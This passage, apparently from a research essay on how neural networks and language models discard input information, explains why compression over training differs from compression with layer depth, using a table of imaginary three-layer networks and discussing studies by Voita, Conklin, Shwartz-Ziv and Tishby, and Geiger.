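Using short contexts creates the opposite problem. A vector's information about the output can't exceed its information about the input when the input is the whole preceding text, but it can when the input is only the current token. If the vector at "is" in "my dog is" recorded only the word "dog", it would contain little information about "is" but would still help to predict "hairy", so the ratio could exceed 1. A high ratio for single tokens may therefore show that a model uses earlier words well, without showing that it has discarded everything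 irrelevant.

### Why training phases and layer stages are independent

Forgetting over training is easy to confuse with forgetting over depth, partly because Queipo-de-Llano et al. and Voita et al. both call ranges of layers "phases". Conklin et al. average over all layers at each point in training, so their curves don't show how layers differ.

The table shows three imaginary networks with three layers each. Each number is the amount of information about the input word, in bits, that can be read from the bottom, middle or top layer.

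| Network | Early in training | Late in training | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 6 to 4 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4, 2 | 6 to 4 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 3 to 4 |

Networks A and B have the same average at both times, but only B ends up with upper layers that hold less information about the word than the lower ones. The average can therefore fall during training without producing stages over depth. Network C gains information during training but ends with the same layers as B, so a network can have these stages without any compression over time. Voita and colleagues measured only the equivalent of the late column, so their curves would look the same for B and C.

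The starting point matters in the 2017 networks because their upper layers already held much less information about the label than the lower ones before training. Each layer also had fewer neurons than the one below. Geiger points out that this limits the estimate, because fewer neurons allow fewer combinations of intervals. In another study, a 12-neuron layer came directly after a two-neuron layer and had a higher estimate throughout training. The decline with depth in networks that narrow may therefore come from their shape. This explanation doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, whose layers all have the same width.

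Forgetting over training and forgetting with depth can still occur together. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the top layers compressed before the lower ones. Li and Subramani's word-identity probes on OLMo 2 7B got worse both over training and with depth. Conklin and colleagues' estimate for the same model supports the trend over training, and their method could test the trend with depth if they reported each layer separately.

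Neither result shows whether the objective decides what the model forgets. Conklin and colleagues followed only next-token models during training, so they could not check whether a masked model, which has a different target, would have preserved different details.
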